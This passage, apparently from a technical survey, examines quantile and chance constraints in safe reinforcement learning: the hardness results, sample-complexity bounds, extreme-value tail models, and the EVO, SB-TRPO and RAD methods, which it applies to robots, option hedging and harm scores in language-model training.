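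The example breaks two assumptions of Li and colleagues' theorem, so it does not refute the theorem. The quantile jumps at p = 0.1, and the Lagrangian is not concave. Giving each policy's cost a narrow bell-shaped distribution around its present value would make the quantile rise continuously, but the best return would still be close to a step function of the limit.

In the robot experiments, TQPO finished within two percentage points of its safety targets, so severe cycling evidently did not occur there. A robot can drive a little more slowly or keep slightly more distance, so it has many options between the extremes. The example is most relevant to tasks with a choice between a clearly dangerous strategy and a clearly safe one. Li and colleagues tested only one cost limit, so their results do not show how the best return changes with the limit.

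### Computational hardness

It can be hard to determine whether a violation probability is below ε, even when the environment is known and there are no decisions to make. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, study this problem for processes with whole-number costs. If each of 50 steps independently adds its own fixed cost with probability ½, the probability of staying within a budget is the share of the 2⁵⁰ possible subsets of these costs whose sum is within the budget. When the costs are large, irregular numbers, nobody knows an efficient way to count those subsets exactly.

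Haase and Kiefer show that this question is hard for PP, a class of problems that includes all of NP, even for a single limit and a process that never returns to an earlier state. If the agent also makes decisions and the constraint combines several limits, the problem is complete for exponential time, so the worst cases provably take time exponential in the length of the description. They also show that finding the smallest budget that suffices with a given probability, which is a quantile, is about as hard as checking a given budget, because a binary search can find it by repeated checks.

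These results depend on large cost values. If the state includes the accumulated cost, computing time grows only polynomially with the budget. A limit of 15 collisions adds 17 possible values, 0 to 15 and one for "over the limit". The robot tasks are hard because of their dozens of continuous sensor readings. The results also concern exact answers, whereas simulating 10,000 episodes estimates a violation probability of 5% with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, however irregular the costs are.

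Finding the best policy is also hard. Lu and Yi (2026) show in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on the violation probability is NP-hard, even when the environment is known. For one-off decisions, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) reports that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the optimum unless P = NP.

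Related constraints are sometimes easier:

- Under an anytime constraint, the accumulated cost must never exceed the budget at any point. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that it is NP-hard to find any non-trivial approximately optimal policy, but that an efficient algorithm exists if the cost may exceed the budget slightly.
- McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives efficient approximations for deterministic policies under expected-cost, anytime and almost-sure constraints, the last of which require the limit to hold with probability one.
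- For CVaR, *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) finds that a constraint on a single quantity does not make two standard planning problems harder, while constraints on several quantities make them NP-hard.

TQPO's theorem does not contradict this, because it sets no limit on the number of updates. A proof that some algorithm always finds the optimum quickly would contradict this, so a fast and general guarantee has to either rely on an assumption about the task or allow a solution that is worse than the optimum.

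### Guarantees for the violation probability

Lu and Yi determine how much data a chance constraint requires when the sets of states and actions are finite and computing time is unlimited. Their learner can sample the next state for any pair of state and action.

1. It draws the same number of samples for every pair and forms the set of transition probabilities that are consistent with them.
2. It adds the remaining budget to the state, rounding the budget down and each cost up, so that rounding never hides a violation.
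3. Working backwards from the end, it computes the highest violation probability that any transition probabilities in the set allow.
4. Among the policies for which this worst case is acceptable, it picks the one with the highest estimated return.

The set of transition probabilities does not depend on the policy, so the safety check is valid for all policies at once, including one that the learner chooses after seeing the data. Let e be the permitted error in the return and h the margin by which the comparison policy stays below ε. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples per pair is

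1/((1−γ)³e²) + 1/((1−γ)h²).

Lu and Yi prove that no method can improve the dependence on these quantities. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return can reach 100. For an error of 0.5 in the return and a margin of half a percentage point, each term is 4 million. The first term is the usual data requirement for learning a good policy without a constraint, so the chance constraint roughly doubles the requirement in this case. However, the fourth step assumes a planner that solves the NP-hard problem, and the theorem assumes that each pair has only a few possible next states.

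The method was tested on a simulated power grid with a battery, with the probability that the discounted line overload exceeded its limit capped at 15%. With 5,000 samples per pair, all 60 trials found the best policy, which had a return of 4.464. A comparison method instead limited the mean cost, tightly enough to guarantee the same 15% cap by Markov's inequality. It returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000 per pair, and its best possible return with perfect knowledge was 4.455. The stricter constraint therefore needed far more data but lowered the best possible return by only 0.2%.

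A second algorithm by Lu and Yi is closer to TQPO. It trains a randomised policy on sampled episodes without estimating the transition probabilities, and the policy takes the time and the remaining budget as inputs. Instead of a changing λ, the algorithm uses a fixed penalty on the square of the excess violation probability. In the example with A and B, the objective becomes 10p − (β/2)(p − 0.1)² for p above 0.1. For β = 1,000, its only maximum is at p = 0.11, so training can settle there instead of cycling, and setting the limit slightly below 0.1 corrects the excess. The theorem gives the number of samples after which the policy is approximately stationary, on average. Like the weaker statement about TQPO, it does not exclude a poor local optimum. It also assumes that training starts from a policy that meets a stricter version of the constraint.

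The safety guarantee comes from a separate test. After training, the algorithm runs the policy on fresh episodes and accepts it only if the observed violation rate is below ε by at least half of a chosen margin. For ε = 5%, a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 18,400 episodes, of which at most 4% may exceed the limit. This is more than three times the 5,000 episodes on which Jung and colleagues trained QCPO, although a test designed for small probabilities would need fewer. The test works for any fixed policy, regardless of the training method, so a designer could apply it to a policy trained with TQPO. A designer who tests several policies and keeps one that passes has to account for the higher chance that an unsafe policy passes by luck.

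### Guarantees for other risk measures

Convexity makes guarantees easier to obtain. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (2020) adds a penalty on the occupation measure to the objective. It proves that, when the penalty is convex, alternating updates converge and the number of samples needed depends on the accuracy in the same way as without the penalty. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses a family of risk measures that includes CVaR in both the objective and the constraints. It applies them to the rewards of individual steps instead of the total over an episode.

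A risk measure that depends only on the distribution of step costs does not limit how often the total cost is too high. Suppose one policy has 10 collisions in every episode, while another has 50 in a fifth of its episodes and none in the rest. Without discounting, both have collisions in the same share of steps, so the measure has the same value for both. But if the limit is 15 collisions per episode, the first policy never exceeds it, while the second exceeds it in 20% of episodes.

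Spectral risk measures do apply to the total. They are weighted averages of the distribution's quantiles, with weights that never decrease towards the worse outcomes. CVaR is a spectral risk measure, but a single quantile is not, because it gives no weight to worse outcomes. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) maximises a spectral risk measure of the return by alternating between two steps. The inner step looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of a fixed function h applied to the total return, and the outer step adjusts h. The paper proves that the inner step converges to an optimal policy for that h, which uses the reward accumulated so far and the current discount as part of its state. Because the risk measure is the objective, the proof involves no penalty weight and does not address the cycling that a constraint can cause.

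## Rare violations and models of the extreme tail

The smallest permitted violation probability ε was 0.02 in the QCPO experiments and 0.05 in the TQPO experiments. A designer may want 0.001 for a robot that works next to people. The quantile constraint has the same form at every ε, but a smaller ε makes it harder to estimate the quantile, to learn from violations and to check the trained policy. The number of episodes needed for each of these grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

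### The sampling error of a quantile

The simplest estimate of the u-quantile sorts the costs of n episodes and takes the one at position u·n. If q is the true quantile, the share of episodes that cost at most q varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of √(u(1−u)/n). Near q, moving the threshold by one unit of cost changes the share by the density f(q). Dividing by the density therefore turns an error in the share into an error in cost:

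standard error ≈ √(u(1−u)/n) / f(q).

An exponential cost with mean m has a density of (1−u)/m at its u-quantile. With 100 episodes, the standard error of the quantile estimate is 0.44m at u = 0.95 and 1.0m at u = 0.99, compared with 0.1m for the mean. To reach a standard error of 0.1m, an algorithm needs 1,900 episodes for the 0.95-quantile and 9,900 for the 0.99-quantile. The latter is about twice as many as QCPO uses in its whole training run.

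The formula no longer holds at u = 0.999, where the estimate from 100 episodes is the highest cost among them. This estimate is below the true quantile in 90% of batches, and it averages 5.2m, while the true quantile is 6.9m. If λ settles where the average estimate equals the limit, 0.56% of episodes exceed the limit, more than five times the permitted 0.1%.

### Batches without violations

At a violation probability of 0.001, a batch of 100 episodes contains 0.1 violations on average, and about nine in ten batches contain none. In those batches, an update that penalises episodes with cost above d gets no information about cost. With n episodes per update and violation probability ε, the ratio of the penalty term's mean to its standard error grows as √(nε), so reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.001 takes 50 times as many episodes per update for the same relative precision. This is not a problem early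 in training, because an untrained policy often exceeds the limit, but the signal weakens as the policy approaches its target and violations become rarer.

Rare violations also make the penalty weight λ hard to adjust. If λ is updated from the violation rate measured in each batch, and the true rate is 0.3% when only 0.1% is permitted, a batch of 100 episodes has a 74% chance of containing no violation. λ therefore falls after about three-quarters of batches, even though the policy violates the limit at three times the permitted rate. The occasional large increases outweigh these decreases on average, but only over many batches.

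### Checking a trained policy

Checking a policy is easier than training one, because the policy stays fixed and the designer only has to count violations. If the violation probability were ε, n independent episodes would all be safe with probability (1−ε)ⁿ. This drops to 5% at about n = 3/ε, since ln 0.05 is close to −3. After 3/ε episodes without a violation, the designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most ε. This takes about 60 episodes for ε = 5% and 3,000 for ε = 0.1%.

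A good policy can easily fail this test. If its true violation rate is ε/2, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/ε episodes without a violation. To pass 95% of the time, its rate must be about ε/60. Allowing one violation raises the number of episodes needed to about 4.7/ε but makes a good policy more likely to pass.

Jung and colleagues measured violation rates over the latest 100 episodes of each run. Even 100 episodes without a violation would only show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3%. Two violations in 100, the number permitted at QCPO's strictest setting, are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.2%, and five with a rate of up to 10.2%. Averaging ten runs gives a much more precise estimate, but it describes the training method rather than the single policy a designer would deploy. The policy was also still changing between the several batches that supplied the 100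 episodes. The results show that QCPO can bring the violation rate to around 2%, but not that any single trained policy has a rate that low.

A policy can be trained with one limit and checked against another. If costs are exponentially distributed, a policy with a 0.95-quantile of 6.5 has a 0.999-quantile of 15. A designer who wants at most 0.1% of episodes to cost more than 15 could therefore train with a limit of 6.5 at ε = 0.05, where violations are frequent enough to learn from, and then check the policy against the limit of 15 at ε = 0.001. The conversion between the two limits depends on the shape of the tail.

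### The generalized Pareto distribution

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, describes the shapes that tails can take. Its peaks-over-threshold method picks a threshold t and looks only at the excess C − t of the episodes that cost more than t. Balkema and de Haan (1974) and Pickands (1975) showed that, for a broad class of distributions, the excess approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as t rises:

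Pr(C − t > y, given C > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ measures how far the excesses spread, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). A positive ξ gives a heavy tail in which very large costs remain fairly likely, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum. QCPO also fits a curve to the tail, using a Weibull distribution, but no comparable theorem supports that choice.

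If a share p of episodes exceeds t, solving for the level that a share ε exceeds gives

q(1−ε) ≈ t + (σ/ξ) · [(p/ε)^ξ − 1].

This formula can estimate quantiles beyond the largest cost in the sample, but the estimates depend heavily on ξ. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes cost more than 15, by 5 on average. With an exponential tail (ξ = 0), the 0.999-quantile is 38. With the same average excess, it is 50 for ξ = 0.3 and 31 for ξ = −0.3. Ten excesses are too few to distinguish these cases, because the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1+ξ)/√k for k excesses, or 0.32 for k = 10 and ξ = 0.

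The next table gives approximate standard errors for 100 episodes whose costs are exponentially distributed with mean m. The threshold is m, so about 37 episodes exceed it.

| Quantile | True value | Sorted costs | Pareto tail, ξ estimated | Exponential tail, ξ known to be 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.0m | 0.44m | 0.35m | 0.35m |
| 0.99 | 4.6m | 1.0m | 0.77m | 0.61m |
| 0.999 | 6.9m | Formula fails | 2.1m | 0.98m |

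Fitting a Pareto tail reduces the error by about a fifth at the first two levels. At the 0.999 level, the error is still almost a third of the quantile, and knowing the tail's shape would halve it.

The threshold is also difficult to choose. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) explain in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that the Pareto approximation may not hold if the threshold is too low, but a high threshold leaves little data for the fit. They choose the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests.

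No choice of threshold helps if a kind of accident is missing from the sample. For example, if a robot often brushes against obstacles and falls down a staircase once in 5,000 episodes, a curve fitted only to the brushes contains no information about the fall.

### Extreme Value Policy Optimization (EVO)

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought the generalized Pareto distribution into constrained reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, EVO, builds on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and co-authors introduced in 2017. Each CPO update maximises the estimated return while keeping the estimated mean cost within the limit and the KL divergence from the old policy below a fixed bound. If the policy's mean cost exceeds the limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost.

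EVO starts from a quantile constraint and splits the quantile into a boundary and an excess beyond it. The boundary is the mean cost. The constraint becomes

E[C] + z ≤ d,  with z = (σ/ξ) · [(1 − ν/p)^(−ξ) − 1],

where p is the share of samples that cost more than the mean and ν is a probability between 0 and p. This is the Pareto formula for the quantile with t at the mean and a violation probability of p − ν. One iteration runs as follows.

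1. Run the current policy and compute the mean cost.
2. Add costs from earlier policies, adjusted for the change in policy.
3. Fit σ and ξ to the excesses over the mean by maximum likelihood, and compute the margin z.
4. Update the policy by CPO, with z added to the estimated mean cost.
5. Change ν by α(E[C] − d), where α is a learning rate, but keep it at zero or above.

If ν stayed fixed, step 4 would hold the violation probability near p − ν. For an exponential cost, p is 0.37. With ν = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the mean would have to be at most 19, and 27% of episodes would exceed the limit. To lower this to 5%, a designer would need ν = 0.32.

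But ν does not stay fixed. When the constraint binds, the mean cost equals d − z, so step 5 changes ν by −αz. ν therefore keeps falling until z is zero, leaving the ordinary constraint E[C] ≤ d. Noise in the measured mean can keep ν above zero, and a training run may end before ν has fallen far. Even so, EVO enforces a limit on the mean with a temporary safety margin, not a violation probability that the designer chooses. The margin grows while the mean is too high and shrinks once it is low enough.

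The policy update also relies on the mean cost. In the printed objective, the only cost term that depends on the new policy is the ordinary cost advantage, and z is computed beforehand. In the linearised version that CPO solves, the printed expression for the current violation omits z, presumably by mistake.

### How EVO reuses extreme samples

Extreme samples are scarce, so EVO also replays samples with unusually high reward or cost more often. It draws each stored sample with a probability proportional to a priority, which adds up how far out the sample lies in the fitted tails of reward and of cost. The printed algorithm updates the policy from fresh samples only, so the replay probably affects just the value networks.

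EVO also includes old costs in the Pareto fit. If the new policy is half as likely as the old one to take an action, EVO halves the recorded cost. This preserves the mean but distorts the tail. Suppose the old policy incurred a cost of 20 in half of its episodes and nothing otherwise, and the new one does so in a quarter. The true 0.9-quantile is 20. After rescaling, half of the old episodes have a cost of 10 and the rest have none, so a limit of 15 appears safe even though the new policy exceeds it in a quarter of its episodes. The usual correction leaves the cost at 20 and gives those episodes a weight of one half.

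### EVO's guarantees

Gao and colleagues prove that after an update the mean cost is at most

d − z + an error term,

where the error term comes from the analysis of CPO and grows with the distance between the old and new policies. If z is at least as large as the error term, the mean stays within the limit. The paper calls this "zero violation", but it concerns the expected cost, and single episodes can still exceed the limit.

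A second theorem states that EVO has a lower violation probability than a method that limits the mean cost. The proof compares upper bounds on the two probabilities, which doesn't establish which probability is lower. It also uses the Pareto distribution for the whole cost, although the algorithm fits it only to the excess over the mean. The bound can also be loose. For an exponential cost with its mean at the limit, the bound is 37% minus ν, where ν depends on the error term and the designer can't choose it.

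According to the third theorem, EVO estimates the quantile with less variance than quantile regression. For the 0.95-quantile of an exponential cost, the paper's formulas give EVO about a third of quantile regression's variance. However, they assume the same number of samples for both methods, while EVO uses only the 37% of episodes whose cost is above the mean. With the correct number, the variance is only 9% lower, and this still assumes that the boundary is known exactly. The theorem also omits the benefit of fitting a curve, because it applies the standard-error formula for sorted costs to the excesses.

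### EVO's experiments

Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. In four of them, a robot drives to goals among hazards or circles inside a boundary. In the other four, a walking, running or swimming robot must stay below a speed limit. Training lasted 10 million steps, with six random seeds. The baselines were CPO, WCSAC, Saute and Simmer. The last two add the remaining cost budget to the state and are designed to prevent all violations. Further experiments included two Lagrangian methods, PPO-Lag and RCPO. QCPO and TQPO were not among the baselines, so the experiments do not show whether a Pareto tail works better than either method.

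The learning curves plot the average return and the average cost. EVO quickly brought the average cost below the limit of 25 and kept it there. CPO had a higher return on one of the navigation tasks but exceeded the limit. WCSAC clearly exceeded it on two tasks, and PPO-Lag oscillated.

The share of episodes above the limit appears only in a combined score, which is the average return over training divided by the sum of that share and a small constant. For each task, the five methods' scores add up to about 1, so five equally good methods would each score about 0.2.

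| Task | EVO | CPO | Saute | Simmer | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, goal | 0.267 | 0.169 | 0.190 | 0.212 | 0.163 |
| Car, circle | 0.237 | 0.147 | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| Point robot, goal | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.172 |
| Point robot, circle | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.191 | 0.211 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.250 | 0.132 | 0.245 | 0.244 | 0.129 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 0.233 | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.224 | 0.146 |
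| Humanoid, speed limit | 0.219 | 0.168 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.186 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.213 | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.180 |

EVO has the highest score on seven tasks. Its lead is clear on the two goal tasks, but on the four speed-limit tasks the best two methods are within 0.005 of each other. Apart from the constant, a method with half the return and half the violations has the same score, so a designer who wants to know the violation rate cannot recover it from the table.

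When Gao and colleagues replaced the adaptive margin with a constant quantile constraint, the policy met the limit but earned less reward. This fits how ν works, since a margin that shrinks once the mean is low enough allows more reward. They fitted the tail to 20 samples in the main experiments, and on one task 10 were enough to stay within the limit. With 20 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, so the fitted tail can hardly be accurate far out. It may not need to be, because z serves as a margin on the mean. The fitting took about 8 seconds of a 12-hour run.

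### Aiming for no violations at all

If any cost counts as a failure, the limit is d = 0 and the tail needs no model. A nonnegative cost has a mean of zero only if it is zero with probability one, so the expected-cost constraint and the probability constraint become the same condition. Methods for constraining the mean then apply in principle, but *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explains why they work badly. With d = 0, the average cost is never below the limit, so the usual update can only raise λ. The policy stays unsafe for a long time if λ starts low, and λ cannot come back down if it rises too high.

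CPO can instead get stuck at a low return, because while the policy incurs any cost, CPO spends each update on reducing it as fast as possible. Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action safely earns a reward and another may cause damage. The best policy enters and always picks the safe action. But because the robot still sometimes picks the dangerous action, entering more often would add to the cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely. If the robot initially enters with probability one half, its return never exceeds half of the optimum.

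Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the permitted KL divergence, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. In practice, it computes one step that is best for reward and one that is best for cost, then takes a weighted average of the two, giving the cost step the smallest weight that meets the requirement. For example, suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. If β = 0.75, the combined step must lower the cost by 1.5, so the cost step gets a weight of 5/6.

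For finite sets of states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal update converges to the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The practical update has a weaker guarantee. With exact gradients and a small enough step, it lowers the cost, and it does not lower the reward if the angle between the cost step and the reward gradient is at most 90 degrees.

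They compared SB-TRPO with ten methods on seven tasks, with five random seeds, 20 million training steps and a cost limit of zero for the other methods. An episode is safe if it has no cost at all. The safe reward is the average return when unsafe episodes count as zero. These are the results for SB-TRPO, CPO and PPO-Lag:

| Task | Safe episodes, SB-TRPO | Safe reward, SB-TRPO | Safe episodes, CPO | Safe reward, CPO | Safe episodes, PPO-Lag | Safe reward, PPO-Lag |
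|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 86% | 7.5 |
| Point robot, push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 | 59% | −0.29 |
| Car, push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 | 65% | −0.13 |
| Point robot, goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 | 47% | 1.3 |
| Car, goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 | 45% | 1.2 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 | 58% | 510 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 | 57% | 18 |

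SB-TRPO was nearly always safe on three tasks and still earned a good reward. CPO was often as safe or safer, but its safe reward was negative on five tasks. On the goal tasks, about a third of SB-TRPO's episodes were unsafe, and their costs were sizable. On the point robot's goal task, for example, 32% of episodes were unsafe and the average cost over all episodes was 18, so the average cost of an unsafe episode was about 56. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

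They also ran four of the other methods with a cost limit of 15. This made nearly every episode unsafe on the swimmer task. On the point robot's goal task, however, the safe reward of C-TRPO, a variant of CPO, rose from −2.2 to 1.2, and 66% of its episodes were safe. That is close to SB-TRPO's result, so a looser limit would have achieved most of the benefit on this task.

The parameter β trades reward against safety, but a designer cannot use it to specify a violation probability. Raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made the trained policies safer but lowered their reward, with a nearly linear tradeoff between the two. The violation rates are also averages over the latest 50 training episodes, and 50 safe episodes in a row only show that a policy's violation rate is below about 6%.

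### Option hedging and language models

Lu and Yi tested a true probability limit outside robotics by capping the probability of an overload at 15% in a simulated power grid. Recent work in finance and on language models uses related conditions.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin train a neural network to hedge an option by trading the underlying stock to offset what the seller owes the buyer. The stock starts at 100, the option pays if the stock ends above 140, and the network adjusts its position on 63 trading days. Rare upward jumps in the stock price cause the largest losses. They minimize the CVaR of the loss at ε = 0.001, with no constraint. One version estimates the CVaR from the worst losses in the sample, and the other from a generalized Pareto model of the tail.

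The method needs pathwise derivatives. These are available for trading losses, because the losses change smoothly with the position, but they are of no use for a robot's collision count.

Over four runs, the Pareto version learned faster for about 15 passes through the data, but the two versions reached a similar CVaR after about 20. On 100,000 new price paths, both had the same average hedging error, and their largest errors were 50.1 with the sample estimate and 48.8 with the Pareto tail. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs, the Pareto version reduced the average error from 17.5 to 10.0 and the 95th percentile from 49.2 to 35.5. Pérez Mendoza and Godin point out that this does not imply an equal reduction in risk across all market conditions.

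For language models, the usual constraint is again on a mean. In safe reinforcement learning from human feedback, one model scores each response for helpfulness, another scores it for harm, and training maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the average harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, want every quantile of the harm score to be lower than that of a reference model. Their algorithm, RAD, measures the improvement by

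∫ (Q_ref(u) − Q(u))⁺ du ≥ κ,

where Q(u) and Q_ref(u) are the u-quantiles of the new and the reference model's harm scores, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. To obtain a gradient, RAD compares quantiles of sampled scores and smooths the comparison.

Because the integral counts only the positive part, it ignores quantiles where the new model is worse than the reference. Suppose the reference model's responses score 10 in 95% of cases and 20 in the rest, while the new model's score 0 in 95% of cases and 1,000 in the rest. The integral is 9.5, which satisfies the constraint for κ = 9, even though the worst responses are far worse and the mean has risen from 10.5 to 50. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not guarantee an improvement at every level. They also allow weights on the quantiles. If all the weight is on one level u, the condition becomes Q(u) ≤ Q_ref(u) − κ,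 which is a quantile constraint with a limit taken from the reference model. They report that their method produced less harmful responses than the usual method, including on a benchmark unlike the training data, and that its helpfulness was competitive.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a language model and then uses a separate statistical test to check whether it meets a limit on harm. The user sets the maximum probability that the method returns an unsafe model. The experiments used three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. According to Chittepu and colleagues, the limit is on expected harm, so a model that passes may still occasionally give very harmful answers.

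A test that counts harmful responses would address this, and language models can easily generate enough samples. If none of 3,000 independent responses exceeded the harm limit, the violation rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts.
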